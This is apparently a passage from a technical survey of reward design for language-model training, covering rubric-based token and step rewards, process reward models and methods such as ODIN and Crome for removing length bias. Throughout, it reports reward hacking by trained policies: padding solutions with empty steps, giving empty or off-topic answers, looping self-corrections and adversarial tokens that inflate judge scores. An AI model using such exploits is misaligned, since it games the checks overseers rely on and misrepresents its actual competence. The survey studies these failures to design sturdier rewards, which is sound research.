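The detoxification experiment shows that scoring smaller units of text can help by itself. The question-answering experiment cannot show how much this contributed, because it also changed the error types and the kind of label the reward models learned from. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), treats which part of the output to assess and how fine to make the criteria as independent choices. Separating their effects would take at least two more policies, one trained with separate error types scored only for whole answers and one trained with a single quality score for each sentence.

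The reward models' accuracy hints that error types matter too. The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model. Both scored whole answers, so smaller units cannot explain the difference. The narrower question was apparently easier to learn, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs and are not strictly comparable.

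### From answer-level verdicts to token rewards

Sentences are still coarse units for some instructions. If a user forbids a particular word, a violation may involve a single token. Earlier token-level methods either used a separate model to mark the relevant text or reweighted tokens using signals such as the policy's own uncertainty. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) connects token rewards to written criteria. Its method, RTT, first checks whether the answer meets each constraint, using rules where possible and a judge otherwise.

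A second model, the relevance discriminator, then estimates how much each token contributed to the verdict. To train it, the researchers collected answers that met a constraint and answers that broke it. They made some violations by asking a language model to change a good answer just enough to break the constraint, and others by leaving the constraint out of the prompt. A strong language model labelled the relevant text.

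For constraint c, the discriminator gives token t a relevance pₜ between 0 and 1. RTT multiplies this by +1 if the answer met the constraint and by −1 if it did not, then normalises the results within the answer:

A_c,ₜ = (±pₜ − mean over the answer's tokens) / standard deviation over the answer's tokens

RTT averages this quantity over all constraints, multiplies the average by 0.5 and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole answer. Normalising within each answer prevents long answers from dominating the calculation, and worked better than normalising across the group in most tests.

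It can also concentrate a great deal of pressure on one token. In a 100-token answer with a single forbidden word, if the discriminator gives that word a relevance of 1 and everything else 0, the word receives −9.9 and every other token +0.1. A mistake by the discriminator can be equally concentrated. The researchers tested this risk indirectly by varying the token weights for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

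| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 83.4 | 31.0 | 56.1 |
| Equal for all tokens | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 |
| Random | 70.4 | 33.0 | 61.8 |
| RTT's discriminator | 85.2 | 34.7 | 76.8 |

All three benchmarks test instruction following. With random weights, the policy scored 13 points lower on IFEval than before training, so badly placed credit can be worse than no credit assignment. Even with the trained discriminator, performance declined once the weight on the token term rose above 0.5.

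Across models and benchmarks, RTT raised the share of prompts with every constraint met by an average of 2.5 points over the strongest answer-level baselines, and it took 8.5% more computing time. In one run, a small Llama model deteriorated sharply when rewarded for the proportion of constraints it met, while training with RTT stayed stable. These are useful gains in instruction following, but the experiments did not measure whether policies learned to fool the judge.

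Some errors can't be traced to a particular token. In one example from *Rubrics to Tokens*, the answer had to begin with "My Answer:" but began with "Answer:". The discriminator assigned low relevance to every token because the error was a missing word. Wu and colleagues had scored completeness over whole answers for much the same reason.

### Assigning rubric criteria to reasoning steps

In mathematics, a response can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, and a program that checks only the answer will reward it in full. Wang and colleagues call this process-outcome decoupling. This problem is the usual argument for process reward models, which learn to score each step. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a judge and a written rubric. The researchers first examined 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.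 In solutions with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% were correct. A single reward for the whole response would reinforce those wrong steps and discourage those correct ones.

SRaR (Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards) has the policy write its solution under numbered step headings. Each problem has a rubric that lists recommended steps, common mistakes and optional insights. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics for about 16,000 problems by comparing correct and flawed solutions. During training, a judge decides which rubric items apply to the solution and assigns each of those to a step. The recommended steps together add at most 0.8, the mistakes subtract at most 1.0, and the insights add at most 1.0.

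SRaR adds up the points for each step and compares them with the points for the same-numbered step in other responses to the problem. Every token in step k then receives

A = GRPO advantage for the outcome reward + (step k's points − mean for step k) / standard deviation for step k

The outcome reward depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct. Comparing steps across solutions is somewhat crude, since step 2 may set up an equation in one and solve it in another.

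Xie and colleagues compared SRaR with Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), which turns the rubric verdicts into one reward for the whole response. Both methods used the same rubrics and judge. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 69.0% with RaR to 72.5% with SRaR for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 73.1% to 75.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one. SRaR also outperformed RaR when the rubric contained only one type of item. The advantage was smaller on programming tasks, between 0.2 and 1.5 points. This comparison is better evidence for rewarding smaller units than the earlier question-answering experiment, because the criteria stayed the same.

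There is less evidence on reasoning quality. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, a separate judge found no wrong steps in SRaR's 14 correct solutions, but found a wrong step in two of RaR's 12.

Xie and colleagues also report less reward hacking with SRaR. RaR's policy often revised and rechecked its work without finishing, which they interpret as a way to collect rubric points for visible effort. On AIME 2025, 48.1% of its responses looped in some form, against 26.5% for SRaR, but the rate was 56.8% before training with either method. The number of self-correction phrases is stronger evidence, since it rose from an average of 0.9 per response to 25.4 with RaR and 14.8 with SRaR. The comparison lacks the figure for a policy trained only on final answers, which is also needed to attribute the increase to the rubric.

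### New opportunities for reward hacking

SRaR also let the policy exploit the way its solution was divided into steps. When the researchers removed the normalisation of each step's points, the policy began to put its entire solution under "Step 1". Criteria that every response met still produced positive rewards, and a single step could receive all of them. Average accuracy fell to 56.8%, not far above the untrained model's 53.4%. Normalisation prevented this collapse, but the policy still decides where its steps begin and end.

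SRaR's formula does not fully support the claim by Xie and colleagues that no response can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric. They argue that keeping the outcome and rubric terms separate prevents this. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, so that each wrong one has an outcome advantage of about −1. If a wrong response is the only one to earn points for step 2, the rubric term for that step is +2.65 and training makes the step more probable. That is desirable if the step is sound, but a step that merely fools the judge gets the same +2.65.

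In a sample of 664 rubric items, the judge agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of verdicts and, where both named a step, on 80.7% of the step assignments. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, only about 72% of such items receive both the verdict and the step that a person would choose. When the judge graded a response again, it gave the same verdict about 98% of the time. Its errors are therefore mostly systematic, which makes them easier for a policy to learn than random ones.

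A more cautious approach uses the verdict on the whole output to decide whether training should reinforce or discourage it, and uses finer feedback only to distribute the credit or blame. *DRACO* (2026) does this for agents that carry out long tasks. Its judge cites the steps behind each rubric verdict, and steps with more passed criteria count as better. The method redistributes the credit or blame for the whole attempt without reversing its sign, so impressive steps are not rewarded in an attempt that the judge marks as worse than the others. However, if the judge is wrong about the whole attempt, the error affects every step.

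## Process reward models: scoring each step of a mathematical solution

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it also reinforces any faulty steps that led to a correct one. One policy had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and gave the correct answer, 12.

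Process reward models target this exploit. They learn from labels on individual steps, whereas an outcome reward model learns only to predict whether the final answer is correct.

### Two early comparisons

The face-mask example comes from a policy trained on final answers in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). The DeepMind team compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions to provide training labels for a process reward model. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and all later ones as incorrect.

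The team measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with right answers, how often at least one step was wrong. For each problem the policy wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one:

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
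| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training on outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training on process model | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two policies gave wrong answers about equally often, but the one trained on final answers reached right answers by faulty reasoning much more often. Process feedback therefore improved the reasoning, which checking final answers doesn't measure. The outcome model did surprisingly well, agreeing with the human step labels on 85% of steps but with the labels it had learned from on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside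 mathematics. The small differences in the last column mean little, because the 3.8% figure ranges from 0.5% to 7.1% depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake.

The last row describes a policy trained on step scores with unusual caution. The policy proposed 96 options for each next step, the process model picked the best, and the policy was later trained to imitate the finished solutions. Each step was compared only with alternatives for the same place, so adding steps brought no extra reward. The researchers also capped solutions at 15 steps and kept the policy from whichever of five training rounds gave the most accurate final answers. When writing a single solution without help from a reward model, this policy got 34.4% of final answers wrong, barely better than the 35.0% for a policy that also started from imitation but then trained on final answers.

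*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made a stronger case for process feedback, with a much larger dataset and models built on GPT-4. The OpenAI team had people label each step of 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 step labels. The team deliberately showed labellers wrong solutions that the current process model rated highly, because each had to contain a mistake the model had missed.

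A solution's score was the product of the process model's estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions solved 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The process model outperformed both majority voting and an outcome model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions gave an accuracy of 72.9% with the process model, 63.8% with the outcome model and 61.3% with majority voting.

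The two large reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They trained every small reward model on the same solutions and varied only the labels. Step labels again gave the best results.

Lightman and colleagues did not train any policy against the step scores. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and used the process model only to select among finished solutions. A fixed model rarely, if ever, writes a solution consisting of fifty empty steps, so it hardly matters how the process model would score one. But training a policy against the step scores can make such solutions common, and their scores then matter a great deal.

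### Padding, and DeepSeek's objections

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen2 model with PPO on mathematical problems, giving it 5 points for a correct answer and adding a process model's score, between 0 and 1, for every step. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of MATH problems. With the answer reward alone, it reached 30.6%. With step scores added, it fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

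The policy had learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. One solution began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and ended with steps containing an emoji or a single word, for a total reward of 146. The process model scored several of the last steps below 0.2, but no score was negative, so even a step rated almost certainly wrong increased the total. Fifty steps scored at 0.12 add 6 points, which is more than the reward for a correct answer.

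The researchers tried two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so that a good step earns nothing and a bad one costs something. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. If the first three scores are r₁, r₂ and r₃, the rewards begin

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + …

and everything except r₁ cancels. The total no longer depends on the number of steps, while the sum from any later step onwards equals that step's own score. With both repairs the policy solved 31.4% of MATH problems. This prevented the collapse, but it was less than one point better than using no process model at all.

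DeepSeek was more sceptical after trying process reward models early in developing its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for not using them. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, a learned process reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek still considers these models useful for ranking finished solutions or guiding a search, and says its failures don't prove the approach unworkable.

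DeepSeek's alternative, rewarding only correct final answers and the required format, raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to solve difficult problems without step scores, although it doesn't show how often the reasoning behind a correct answer is valid. DeepSeek gives weaker evidence for its objections to process reward models. Its account of the failed attempts contains no measurements, and it supports its claim that hacking is inevitable by citing the 2022 overoptimisation experiments, which used reward models that scored whole answers.

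*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) supports the first two objections. The paper divided solutions at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, and scored the parts with a judge, rules that checked intermediate values, or measures of the policy's uncertainty. None of these designs gave a useful training signal at any of three model sizes. Where a plausible signal existed, it was specific to the task, and what worked for linear algebra differed from what worked for logical inference.

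### Sums and minimums

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the main fault lies in how training combines the step scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. Compare two solutions under this rule and two alternatives:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
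| Five trivial steps and one false step | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The process model correctly gives high scores to the true steps and a low score to the false one, yet the sum of its scores favours the invalid solution by 1.9 points. The minimum and the product both rank the solutions correctly, and neither can rise when a policy adds a step. Lightman and colleagues used the product to select solutions, and later researchers usually used the minimum. A process model could therefore do well at selection and fail in training partly because training summed the step scores and selection did not.

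Negative scores for wrong steps don't solve the problem. In one example from Cheng and colleagues' training, the first three of nine steps discussed how to approach a problem, and the other six tried to solve it but made several errors. Under the sum rule, the first three steps received credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and the other six all received negative credits. Training on these credits would encourage the policy to discuss problems rather than solve them, and policies trained this way did learn to stop after the discussion.

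The team's method, PURE (Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning), uses the minimum. Let w be the worst step of a solution with n steps. The credit for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps before the worst one share its score because they led up to it. Steps after it receive nothing because they can't change the minimum. To avoid rewriting the training code, the researchers transform each score and then let the program add up the results as usual:

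rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The exponential gives low scores much more weight than high ones, and a smaller T brings the sum of the transformed scores closer to the minimum. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the transformed scores sum to 0.101 for the six-step solution in the table and 0.9 for the three-step solution. In the nine-step example, the milder transform at T = 1 already made every credit negative, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

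### PURE in training

Cheng and colleagues trained a process model with 7 billion parameters on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version of each policy learned only from step scores and another only from checked answers. A third learned from step scores on every problem and from checked answers on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

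| Policy | Before training | Step scores only | Checked answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had dropped to around 30, well below its starting point. Adding checked answers did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum rule, runs that used step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as the answer-only run to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

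The comparison of sums and minimums is convincing because the collapse was so early and severe. The evidence for adding step scores to checked answers is weaker. Most of the combined method's lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two versions each scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks it averaged about 46%, against about 45% for each of the other versions. The gains on the other two models were smaller but more evenly spread. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, so the results don't show what happened to the step-score policies later.

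Every run that relied on step scores alone eventually ended in reward hacking. In the run described in most detail, the share of correct answers dropped sharply at training step 270 while the step-score reward rose. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening cannot reflect the fact that no solution follows.

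A similar exploit appeared with a different baseline for comparing solutions, which penalised those with more steps. The policy put everything into one enormous step, so its steps could no longer be scored separately. Changing the baseline removed this exploit, but the minimum rule still favours short solutions, whereas the sum encourages padding. Suppose each step has an independent 10% chance of a low score. A one-step solution then has a 10% chance of a low minimum, while a ten-step solution has a 65% chance.

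### Process models under pressure

Later experiments confirm that changing the rule for combining scores alters the exploit more reliably than it removes it. Cheng and colleagues had hoped that generative process models, which write out an assessment before giving a score, would recognise empty answers. *ScalePRM*, released later in 2025, used such models to train policies and still encountered several exploits. Policies appended further solutions to their answers when no rule fixed the format. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution 60%, policies wrote more and more steps.

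Padding can raise an average score, even though an average doesn't grow automatically with length, because easy steps dilute a bad one. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63, and adding seven trivial steps at 0.9 raises the average to 0.82. Another method in the *ScalePRM* experiments, which also divided step rewards by the number of steps, had the opposite effect and drove policies to write solutions with a single step unless the designers added a penalty.

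How a process reward model is trained can also affect when hacking begins. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a model trained on step labels with one trained without them, using each as the only reward for a Qwen2.5-7B policy. Hacking began substantially later with the unsupervised model, and the policy stayed closer to its starting point, but it too eventually learned to write one step and stop. A third version of the process model eliminated these trivial answers, but the policy then put its full solution into one long step.

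Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three open process reward models, two from Skywork and one from Qwen, by altering existing solutions, searching for text that raised the models' scores, and training policies against them. Rephrasing or padding a solution hardly changed its score. But when the researchers attached a solution to the wrong question, the Qwen model usually still gave it a high score, while the larger Skywork model typically lowered the score by about 0.8. The Qwen model was better at detecting false assumptions in the reasoning, though it missed many.

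The second test was a search for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to AIME problems. With the smaller Skywork model, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens also raised scores on problems from another year. Many of them were connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The search was much less effective against the larger Skywork model and failed completely against the Qwen model, which scores a solution as the minimum of its step scores.

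That resistance did not carry over to policy training. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on AIME problems with only the process reward reached rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of problems. The Skywork reward led to elaborate but faulty reasoning, and the Qwen reward led to very short answers that avoided mistakes by saying almost nothing, much like those of PURE's policy. The researchers attribute about 43% of the increase in reward to stylistic shortcuts.

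AIME is very hard for a policy of this size, so we can infer little from the low accuracy alone about how much harm training did. The high scores for failed solutions are more informative. Tiwari and colleagues go too far in concluding that current process models detect fluent text instead of checking reasoning. The larger Skywork model lowered its score when a fluent solution was attached to the wrong question, which a pure fluency detector would not have done.

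Padding also occurs outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques of answers and rewarded it for matching human critiques. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model's critiques covered, the model wrote too many critiques. A more balanced measure worked for longer, until the model began repeating identical critiques. The judge that compared the critiques was then instructed to check for repetition first.

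### Step scores alongside an answer check

The more successful systems tend to check the final result as well. SRaR, the step-wise rubric method, adds its step scores to an outcome reward. PRIME, an earlier method from 2025, derives step rewards from a process model learned without step labels and combines them with checked answers. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a PRIME policy averaged 48.9% on the five benchmarks, slightly above the 48.0% of a policy trained from the same base model on checked answers. For programming, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO, which makes the reward for reasoning depend on what happens when the code runs, similar to the conditional length reward in the GDPO experiments.

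An answer check keeps the policy from gaining by giving empty answers, provided that the step rewards cannot outweigh it. In PURE, checking a tenth of the problems kept training about as stable as checking all of them. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores in a run that combined both rewards, the policy suddenly began writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in correct answers. The answer check accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. The team then withheld the reward from solutions that a repetition detector flagged, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. The process reward model did not catch the repetition either, because its training data contained nothing like it.

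Proofs and other open-ended arguments often have no final answer that a program can check. Step scores would be most valuable there, because nothing else distinguishes a sound argument from one that merely reaches the expected conclusion. But a policy trained on those scores would lack the answer check that stabilised PURE, and developers would find it harder to tell when to stop training. In the run that used only step scores, the researchers could see hacking begin at training step 270 because they were still recording how many final answers were correct.

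## Removing spurious features: from ODIN's length correction to Crome

A reward model can learn to favour long answers even when its human labellers cared only about content. ODIN, a method from 2024, corrects only for length, while other methods also try to remove spurious features that nobody has specified.

### How length becomes a signal of quality

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that this can happen even with unbiased labels. A hidden variable, user engagement, makes answers both better and longer. The preference score is Y = 2C + noise, where C is content quality, so length has no effect of its own. But the reward model receives only a noisy measurement of C, along with the exact length. Since longer answers tend to be better, length helps predict C, and the model gives it a positive weight. A policy can then increase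 its reward by padding its answers.

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose content and length each equal the hidden variable plus independent noise, the measurement of content adds more noise, and every source has a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of Y is then

1.2 × measured content + 0.4 × length

If content were measured exactly, the weights on content and length would be 2 and 0. When the measurement is inexact, length helps to rank existing answers. Measured content and length together explain 70% of the variation in quality, while measured content alone explains 67%. Using length becomes harmful when a policy can add length without adding content. An accuracy test on ordinary answers can therefore give a higher score to the reward model that is easier to exploit.

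Other surface features can gain influence in the same way. Wang and colleagues call traits such as verbosity and deferential formatting "survivor features", because they survive when many qualities are compressed into one score.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023), an early investigation of length in RLHF, tested remedies including stronger KL penalties, a limit on output length and training pairs with balanced lengths. According to *ODIN*'s (2024) summary of the results, the changes to PPO lowered the reward and still let answers grow longer than the starting model's. The changes to the reward model either reduced its accuracy or left a substantial correlation with length.

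Length can still account for much of a measured improvement. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs. An ordinary reward model chose the better and worse answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference system, the policy's win rate was 77.7%, but only 52.4% after the benchmark's correction for length.

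### ODIN's two scores

ODIN, developed at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, gives the reward model two outputs computed from the same features, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). It separates length from quality during training with a three-part loss, whereas ArmoRM subtracts a verbosity score after training.

The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum r_Q + r_L, so the two outputs together must explain people's choices. A length loss then pushes them apart:

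|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

Here L is the number of tokens and ρ is the Pearson correlation across a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when r_L is perfectly correlated with length and r_Q is uncorrelated with it. The last term, |W_Q · W_L|, is the absolute value of the dot product between the two outputs' weight vectors, and it encourages the outputs to rely on different features.

Before reinforcement learning, the developers discard r_L. In the earlier example about February 1900, the reward gave 1 point for correctness and 0.8 points per hundred words. Ideally, r_Q would learn the first term and r_L the second. Their sum would still predict that people choose the long, wrong answer 63% of the time, because they did in the training data. But reinforcement learning would use only r_Q, which gives the correct answer 1 point and the wrong one 0.

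The team trained ODIN on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and rated. Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

ODIN still prefers longer answers, which those figures don't show. When the better answer was shorter, the ordinary reward model chose correctly 39.3% of the time and ODIN 45.4%. When the better answer was longer, their accuracies were 86.8% and 82.4%. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary reward model preferred it in about 78% of them and ODIN in about 73%.

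A likely reason is that the length loss mostly compares answers to different prompts. A score can be uncorrelated with length across prompts and still be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt, for instance if prompts that need long answers receive lower scores overall.

ODIN trained policies against the corrected score using PPO and ReMax, an algorithm that needs less compute. GPT-4 was the reference judge, but it also tends to favour long answers, so the paper compared policies at similar average lengths. From 210 tokens upwards (the starting model averaged 220), ODIN's best policies beat the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model, even though the latter had a larger search over training settings, including caps on the reward and a direct penalty for length. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN policies' answers at matched lengths, and the gap widened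 as answers got longer.

### When length carries real quality

When a question needs a long answer, removing the influence of length can also remove information about quality. Suppose four answers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and only the two longest are correct. Correctness then has a correlation of 0.89 with length, so ODIN's length loss would penalise a quality score that measured correctness perfectly.

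To remove the linear relationship with length, one would have to use

correctness − 0.4 × length in hundreds of words

The four scores are then −0.4, −0.8, −0.2 and −0.6, and the wrong 100-word answer scores higher than the correct 400-word one. ODIN's preference loss counteracts this, so the outcome depends on how much weight the developers give each loss.

The DPO experiment by Srivastava and colleagues suggests that ODIN can lower win rates substantially. Their ODIN policy wrote answers about half as long as those of the policy trained with an ordinary reward model. Correcting for length raised its win rate only from 38.5% to 41.5%, well below the ordinary policy's corrected 52.4%. ODIN may have removed useful information along with the bias, or its reward model may simply have been weaker in this setting. The test also relied on a competing team's use of ODIN.

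In ODIN, the developers decide that length is spurious, and the loss corrects only for length. A policy that can no longer raise its reward by padding responses may still raise it through flattery or attractive formatting.

### InfoRM's bottleneck

*InfoRM* (2024) avoids the need for a list of spurious features. It places an information bottleneck between the language model's features and the reward, so that only some of the information about an answer can get through. An encoder turns each answer into a random vector S. The follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), gives the training objective as

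I_preference − β · I_bottleneck

The first term measures how much S reveals about which answer people preferred. The second measures how much information S retains about the answer, and β sets how heavily that information is penalized. Both terms are hard to calculate, so training uses bounds. For the second term, the bound is the KL divergence between the distribution of S for a given answer and a reference distribution. A detail that does not affect S adds nothing to this penalty, so training pushes the model to drop details unless they help predict preferences.

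Length often helps predict preferences. In the simulation, it improved the prediction of quality, and it is simple to encode. The bottleneck can remove information that is irrelevant to the labels, but this still leaves some information that is irrelevant to quality.

The follow-up paper also uses S to look for reward hacking. It measures how far a trained policy's answers lie from the starting model's answers, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out the starting model's answers are. It checks these distances against answers that GPT-4 identified as hacked. The distances could reveal an exploit that nobody has named, if the exploit makes answers unusual in the compressed representation.

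### CausalRM and gradient reversal

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend InfoRM by dividing the representation in two. Their method, CausalRM, calculates the reward from a "causal" vector z_c and leaves the other information to a "non-causal" vector z_nc. The reward model minimises

L_pref + λ₁·KL_c + λ₂·L_rec + λ₃·KL_nc − λ₄·L_adv

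L_pref is the usual preference loss, calculated from z_c alone. The two KL terms limit how much information each vector carries. L_rec measures how well a decoder can reconstruct the language model's original features from both vectors, which discourages the encoder from discarding all the information.

L_adv is the loss of an adversary, a small output head that predicts people's preferences from z_nc. The adversary is trained to minimize this loss while the encoder is trained to maximize it, so the encoder learns to remove information about preferences from z_nc. A gradient reversal layer allows both to be trained in one step by passing z_nc to the adversary unchanged and flipping the sign of the gradient on its way back to the encoder.

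This does not guarantee that z_c contains only causes of quality. If length predicts the labels, the adversary pushes length out of z_nc, and the reconstruction loss then favors encoding it in z_c. Only the information limit on z_c discourages this. The labels still determine what counts as relevant, so calling z_c "causal" overstates what the loss can ensure.

The experimental results are nevertheless good. Yang and colleagues used PPO to train policies from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then checked their final answers. "Familiar" problems in the table come from GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the training data:

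| Reward model | Ranking accuracy, familiar | Ranking accuracy, other datasets | Policy accuracy, familiar | Policy accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM ranked existing solutions almost as well as the ordinary reward model, but the policy trained against it collapsed. Its predicted reward diverged sharply from the share of correct answers, the usual sign of reward hacking. The collapse may be specific to this setup, since InfoRM did much better in the same team's dialogue experiments.

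CausalRM clearly outperforms the ordinary reward model, but GoalRM achieved most of the same gain without separating causal from non-causal features. GoalRM uses a contrastive loss to learn to distinguish preferred from rejected answers, and its policies finished within 1.5 points of CausalRM's on both sets of problems.

In dialogue, a Qwen3-Max judge preferred the CausalRM policy to the ordinary one in 54.8% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 12.1%, with ties in the rest. Against GoalRM, it preferred CausalRM in 42.3% of comparisons and GoalRM in 16.1%.

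Yang and colleagues also tested how length affects reward scores. In mathematics, the competing reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions, the opposite of the usual bias in chat. A length penalty would have made this bias worse. CausalRM's average score barely changed with length, but the comparison grouped solutions to different problems together, so it does not show which of two solutions to the same problem CausalRM would score higher.

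In a more direct test, the researchers added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. If it was added to each answer independently, only one answer has the prefix in 68% of pairs, and in 94% of those it is the preferred one. They then added the prefix to test answers regardless of quality. The ordinary reward model's accuracy on familiar data fell by 11.4 points, InfoRM's by 4.0 and CausalRM's by 1.7.

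The researchers call this sycophantic bias, but the prefix expresses no agreement with the user's opinions and is closer to a formatting cue. The test also covered only the reward models' rankings, so it does not show whether a policy would have learned to add the prefix.

### How Crome builds its training pairs

Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling) changes the training data instead of the reward model's internal structure. Srivastava and colleagues developed it mainly at Google DeepMind, released it in 2025 and published the final version at ICLR 2026. For each question, a language model called the oracle (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) names five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy or relevance.

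The oracle then edits existing answers, one attribute at a time. It may make a rejected answer more accurate or a preferred one less accurate, while trying to change little else. The original and the edited version form a counterfactual pair, in which the edit approximates how the same answer would have looked with one attribute changed. The version better on that attribute gets the "preferred" label. For the February question, an edit might change "28" to "29" and keep every other word, so the two answers differ only in correctness.

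To teach the reward model what to ignore, Crome pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. In one example, two summaries of a seventeenth-century comedy appear under a question about the RS232 and RS485 standards for data transmission. Neither summary answers it, so differences in length or style should not matter. The loss for a tie is

−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. Suppose the 10-word and 200-word answers about February appear under a question about boiling eggs. Both now get 0 for correctness, but the invented length bonus still separates them by 1.52, which raises the loss to 0.96. Training can reduce it by lowering the weight on length.

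The reward model could also reduce the loss by learning to give equal scores only when both answers are off-topic. It would then still favor length when the answers fit the question. Experiments therefore have to test whether it learns to ignore length in those cases too.

The researchers started with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Edits and ties expanded this roughly twentyfold, but they kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model judged wrongly or with little confidence. The final dataset was about 3.5 times the original size. Creating the answers cost about $120, and training the reward model cost about $300.

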